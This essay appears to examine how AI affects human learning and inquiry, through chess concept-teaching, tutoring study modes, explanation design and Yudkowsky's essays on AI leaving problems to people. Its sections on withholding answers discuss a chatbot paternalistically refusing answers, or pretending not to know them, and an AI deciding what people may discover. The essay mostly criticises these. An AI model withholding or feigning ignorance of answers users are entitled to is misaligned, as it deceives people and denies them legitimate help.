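| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. In AlphaZero's line, the bishop first went to a square that would provoke Black into pushing a pawn, then retreated to the sensible square. The detour weakened the defences around Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this idea, but solved two of the four new ones.

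All the grandmasters improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. The new puzzles may also have been easier, or the players may have learned to expect strange moves. When Schut and colleagues taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared lessons on a particular idea with lessons on random positions, and it learned less from the random positions. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

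Some lessons failed. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about valuing space above captured pieces, but missed its move in a new puzzle on the same idea. Players sometimes mentioned the right move in their comments but chose another, perhaps because they trusted familiar strategies more. Schut and colleagues also point out that AlphaZero assumes a perfect opponent and is never short of time, so some of its ideas may be hard for people to learn.

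The study is modest evidence that people can understand something a machine found first, since the grandmasters had to apply what they learned to new cases. But teaching them took a team of researchers, and the pupils were among the best chess players in the world. Ideas are also easier to test in chess, because researchers can use a much stronger program to check whether a move was good. Someone who extracted an unfamiliar idea from a model of the immune system would have to test it in a laboratory before teaching it to anyone.

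### Explaining answers to everyone else

Most people will have to rely on whatever explanation a chatbot gives them. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, want AI systems to support people's reasoning rather than replace it. For example, a system could ask someone with notes for an essay what she thinks of their structure instead of offering to write the essay, provided she wants this kind of help. When a system gives an answer, they want it to show how it got there, how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would prove the answer wrong.

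More explanation doesn't always help. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which people either ignored complicated explanations or trusted the system more just because it had given one. They also acknowledge that the reasoning a language model displays may be a justification made up afterwards, so a reader could study it and still not learn how the model reached its answer. Questions may work better. In a 2023 experiment they cite, Danry and colleagues found that people judged the logic of statements more accurately when an AI framed its explanation as a question than when it stated the reason.

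The right amount of help also depends on the person. *Proof Interfaces for Exploratory Mathematics* (2026) describes the Hazel Prover, a program that lets people work through mathematics with an adjustable amount of automation. Users can set it to carry out single steps or to simplify an expression. A student learning algebra needs to do most of the steps herself, with some guidance, but an engineer deriving equations of motion may want the program to do the algebra. The program can also turn the finished derivation into a formal proof. The case studies examined which kinds of mathematics it suits, from the order of operations to numerical methods, but did not test whether people learn more with it.

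### Systems that make people work first

OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Anthropic and Google introduced similar modes the same year. A student in study mode who asks for the solution to an equation typically gets a question about what she has tried, then a hint and a check on whether she can do the next step. OpenAI created the mode by giving the model different instructions, and students can switch it off mid-conversation.

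Trials of similar systems are encouraging. In the Turkish school experiment, a tutor that gave hints avoided the harm done by an ordinary chatbot. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the education company Eedi, describes a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Some got help with mathematics by chat from a human tutor, and others from an AI that Google had trained for teaching, with a human tutor approving or editing each of its messages. On a new topic, pupils who had worked with the AI solved 66.2% of the problems, compared with 60.7% for those who had worked with a human alone. Google has an interest in that result, and the trial did not test the AI without human supervision.

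Neither trial shows what students do when they can get the answer with one click. The Chinese pupils who took up AI mostly seem to have let it do their homework, so many students would probably switch study mode off when they most needed it. The mode is likely to help students who already want to learn or whose teacher can see the screen. A useful trial of a commercial study mode would let students switch it off, then test them without AI some weeks later.

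Adults also tend to dislike obstacles to getting AI advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked people to choose ingredients that would make a meal healthier, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, wait for it, or click a button to request it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately saw the advice with an explanation, but the designs that reduced this error most received the worst ratings.

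These ratings matter to a company that earns more when customers keep coming back. Marchal and colleagues note that the industry is moving towards business models that depend on retaining users. If one developer made its chatbot more demanding, people could switch to a competitor that simply answered. Marchal and colleagues suggest a market in which people choose between systems with different approaches to learning, and independent tests and clear labels show what each system does. This would help someone looking for a demanding tutor, but it would do little for a student who wanted to finish her homework before dinner. Her choice might still leave her class with fewer people able to explain the subject.

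### A student and a cancer researcher ask for the same thing

Suppose a student and a cancer researcher both ask an AI why a tumour has stopped responding to a drug. The student has a textbook case for an assignment. Thousands of people already know the answer, which is that the tumour acquired a second mutation in the protein the drug targets. The researcher has data from patients whose tumours resist every existing drug, and nobody knows why.

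The AI could reasonably make the student work for the answer. It might suggest that he compare the tumour's genes before and after treatment, then wait while he looks for a difference. His answer is of almost no use to anyone else, so no patient is worse off if this takes him half an hour, and he gets practice at the kind of reasoning the assignment was meant to teach.

A researcher who asks an AI a question should get the answer at once. If that answer were the only thing holding up a treatment that would prevent 100,000 deaths a year, each day's delay would mean about 270 more deaths. The AI could also give her the evidence for its answer, the main alternative explanation, and an experiment that would distinguish the two. She could start the experiment while she worked out whether the AI's answer made sense. She would still be leading the inquiry, because she could contest the answer and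 would decide what to do with it.

A single policy would fail either the student or the researcher. If the AI always answered, the student could hand in the assignment without learning anything, and if it always gave hints first, the researcher would lose time that patients might not have. The AI can't reliably tell the two apart, since a student can claim to be a researcher. Many people are also both, such as a doctoral student who needs to learn how to analyse a tumour and whose results could affect a clinical trial next month.

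Mistaking a researcher for a student could do far more harm than the reverse, because people could die if the AI withholds an answer from a researcher, while a student who is given the answer misses a lesson he can probably take another day. This is a good reason for an AI to answer by default and to withhold answers only when a user has asked it to or has joined a course that requires it. This default won't help students who never choose the harder option, so universities would still need to test what people can do without AI.

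### Whether it is paternalistic to withhold an answer

Overriding an adult's choice for her own good is paternalistic. Marchal and colleagues ask how much difficulty an AI should add to someone's work and when anyone is entitled to add it, without claiming to have settled either question. They point out that a person's goals can conflict. She may want both to satisfy her curiosity now and to understand the subject properly, and a quick answer serves the first goal while somewhat hindering the second.

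One way to respect both goals is to let her decide in advance. On Monday, she could tell her chatbot not to give her any solutions until Friday, and it would refuse if she asked for one on Wednesday night. She would have chosen the restriction herself, like someone who asks a friend to hide their cigarettes. If the company instead decided that she needed the practice and had the chatbot pretend not to know the answer, it would be deceiving her as well as being paternalistic, and she might waste days looking elsewhere for something she could have had immediately.

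Some reasons for withholding an answer are not paternalistic. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a regulator makes AI advice less accurate so that people keep adding to shared knowledge, which mainly benefits others. Each person gets a worse answer for the community's sake, a little like paying a tax. A legislature might be entitled to impose that burden after a public debate, but it is hard to see what would entitle a software company to do so.

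### Sending questions back to people

An AI could also help people consult one another. When unsure of an answer, it could direct the user to someone who has worked on the problem. Or it could answer immediately and then, with the user's permission, publish the question and answer on a site where other people could correct them. This would restore a searchable archive and information about what people don't understand, both of which the community loses when people ask chatbots in private.

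Some existing systems have a community review an AI's work. In 2025, the social network X began letting AI programs draft Community Notes, which are short corrections attached to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful, so people still decide whether the AI was right. In mathematics, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, including Terence Tao, 2026) presents an AI system with a community platform where people can inspect and check its work. Such a platform is useful only if enough people have the time and knowledge to check the work.

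Human experts could handle only a tiny share of the questions people ask AI systems. ChatGPT's users sent it about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. If it had passed one in every 10,000 to experts, they would have received 250,000 questions a day, about 40 times as many as Stack Overflow got in its busiest year. The system would have to select questions carefully, such as common ones that it answers badly. Some questions would also be unsuitable for publication because they contain medical details or company secrets.

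As AI improved, there would be fewer questions that people could answer better than it could. Passing the other questions to a forum would mean giving the people who asked them slower and perhaps worse answers to keep the forum active. Publishing the AI's answer alongside the question avoids the delay, but experts may see little point in answering a question an AI has already answered well. They might do it for pay, or because they enjoy the company. A researcher could test this by giving some forums a steady supply of questions from a chatbot and seeing whether their members answered more and whether newcomers stayed.

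Marchal and colleagues want governments and companies to invest in the people who look after a society's knowledge, including academics, librarians, editors and journalists. They also propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have checked. Libraries, universities and cultural organisations would maintain them, and people and AI systems could use them to settle what is true.

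A sanctuary would be useful if AI-written text made other sources unreliable. However, its contents would go out of date, and consulting it would not by itself preserve people's ability to inquire. The people updating it would have to investigate new claims and judge the evidence, so maintaining a sanctuary might protect human inquiry better than the collection itself would.

Marchal and colleagues propose these measures but report no trial of them. They admit that deskilling could take years to appear and that there is no agreed way to measure the health of a community's knowledge. A government that funded a sanctuary might therefore wait a long time to learn whether it had worked.

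### An AI that leaves problems unsolved

*Amputation of Destiny*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for his warnings about advanced AI, criticises a fictional society for leaving people too little to do. In Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, very intelligent machines called Minds run a civilisation that has abolished money and can satisfy almost any demand. Yudkowsky complains that when people want something, they ask a Mind, which provides it instead of telling them to work it out for themselves. People in the Culture play extremely complicated games, but the results have no lasting effect on their lives. He compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who is so powerful that the children hardly need to be there.

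Yudkowsky does not conclude that people should do without powerful AI. He would prefer to avoid making AIs that are themselves people, so that humans don't become minor characters in someone else's story. He also thinks humans should become more intelligent over time. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), he suggests that a powerful AI could improve the general rules people live under and let them plan their own futures within those rules, rather than arranging each outcome for them. For example, it might prevent fatal accidents without choosing anyone's career.

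In research, this kind of restraint might mean that an AI cures diseases but leaves pure mathematics to people. Nobody has tested whether people would value the problems left to them, because no AI yet has such broad abilities. The restraint must not apply to urgent problems. If an AI could cure malaria but withheld the cure so that a biologist could discover it, people would die in the meantime.

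It is hard to know in advance which problems an AI can safely leave for people to solve. G. H. Hardy was proud that number theory had no practical use, but it later became the basis of much of the encryption that protects online payments. An AI could secretly investigate a problem to check that nobody needed the solution, but then it would already have the solution. If it didn't investigate, it might leave people without something important. An AI that understood the subject well might judge a problem's importance without solving it, though it would sometimes be wrong.

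Restraint also gives the AI, or whoever controls it, the power to decide what people may find out for themselves. Many people want human-led inquiry because they want to avoid that kind of dependence. The problem would be less serious if people chose which fields to reserve for human inquiry and could change their minds. But every sufficiently capable AI would have to respect the choice, since a single one that didn't could quickly publish the answers.

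Even if everyone agreed that AI should leave some problems for people to solve, working on a problem that an AI could solve at once might not give people what they missed. It would still suit someone who wants to understand a subject. But someone who wants to contribute a theorem would know that other people lack it only because the AI is withholding it. She would be a little like a trainee lifeguard who rescues a swimmer while an expert stands by and lets the swimmer struggle. The trainee really did rescue the swimmer, but she might not be proud of it once she learned why the expert hadn't moved.

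The comparison is less damaging when nobody suffers from the delay. If a community decides to reserve a branch of geometry for people, its members don't know the answers, and the first person to find one tells the others something they wanted to know. Some mathematicians would find that satisfying. Others would feel that the AI was humouring them, and pointing out that the proof was difficult wouldn't change their minds.

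An AI could instead give people new things to investigate without withholding what it knows. Hadari and Koberda propose a programme they call natural mathematics, in which researchers would create communities of AI systems, give them different starting concepts, abilities or standards, and compare the mathematics they develop. If most communities arrived at something like our idea of a number, that would suggest the idea isn't just an accident of human history. If they didn't, people would learn something about how their own minds had shaped mathematics. An AI could presumably make the comparison too, so the programme would give people more to study, but not a subject in which only they could make discoveries.
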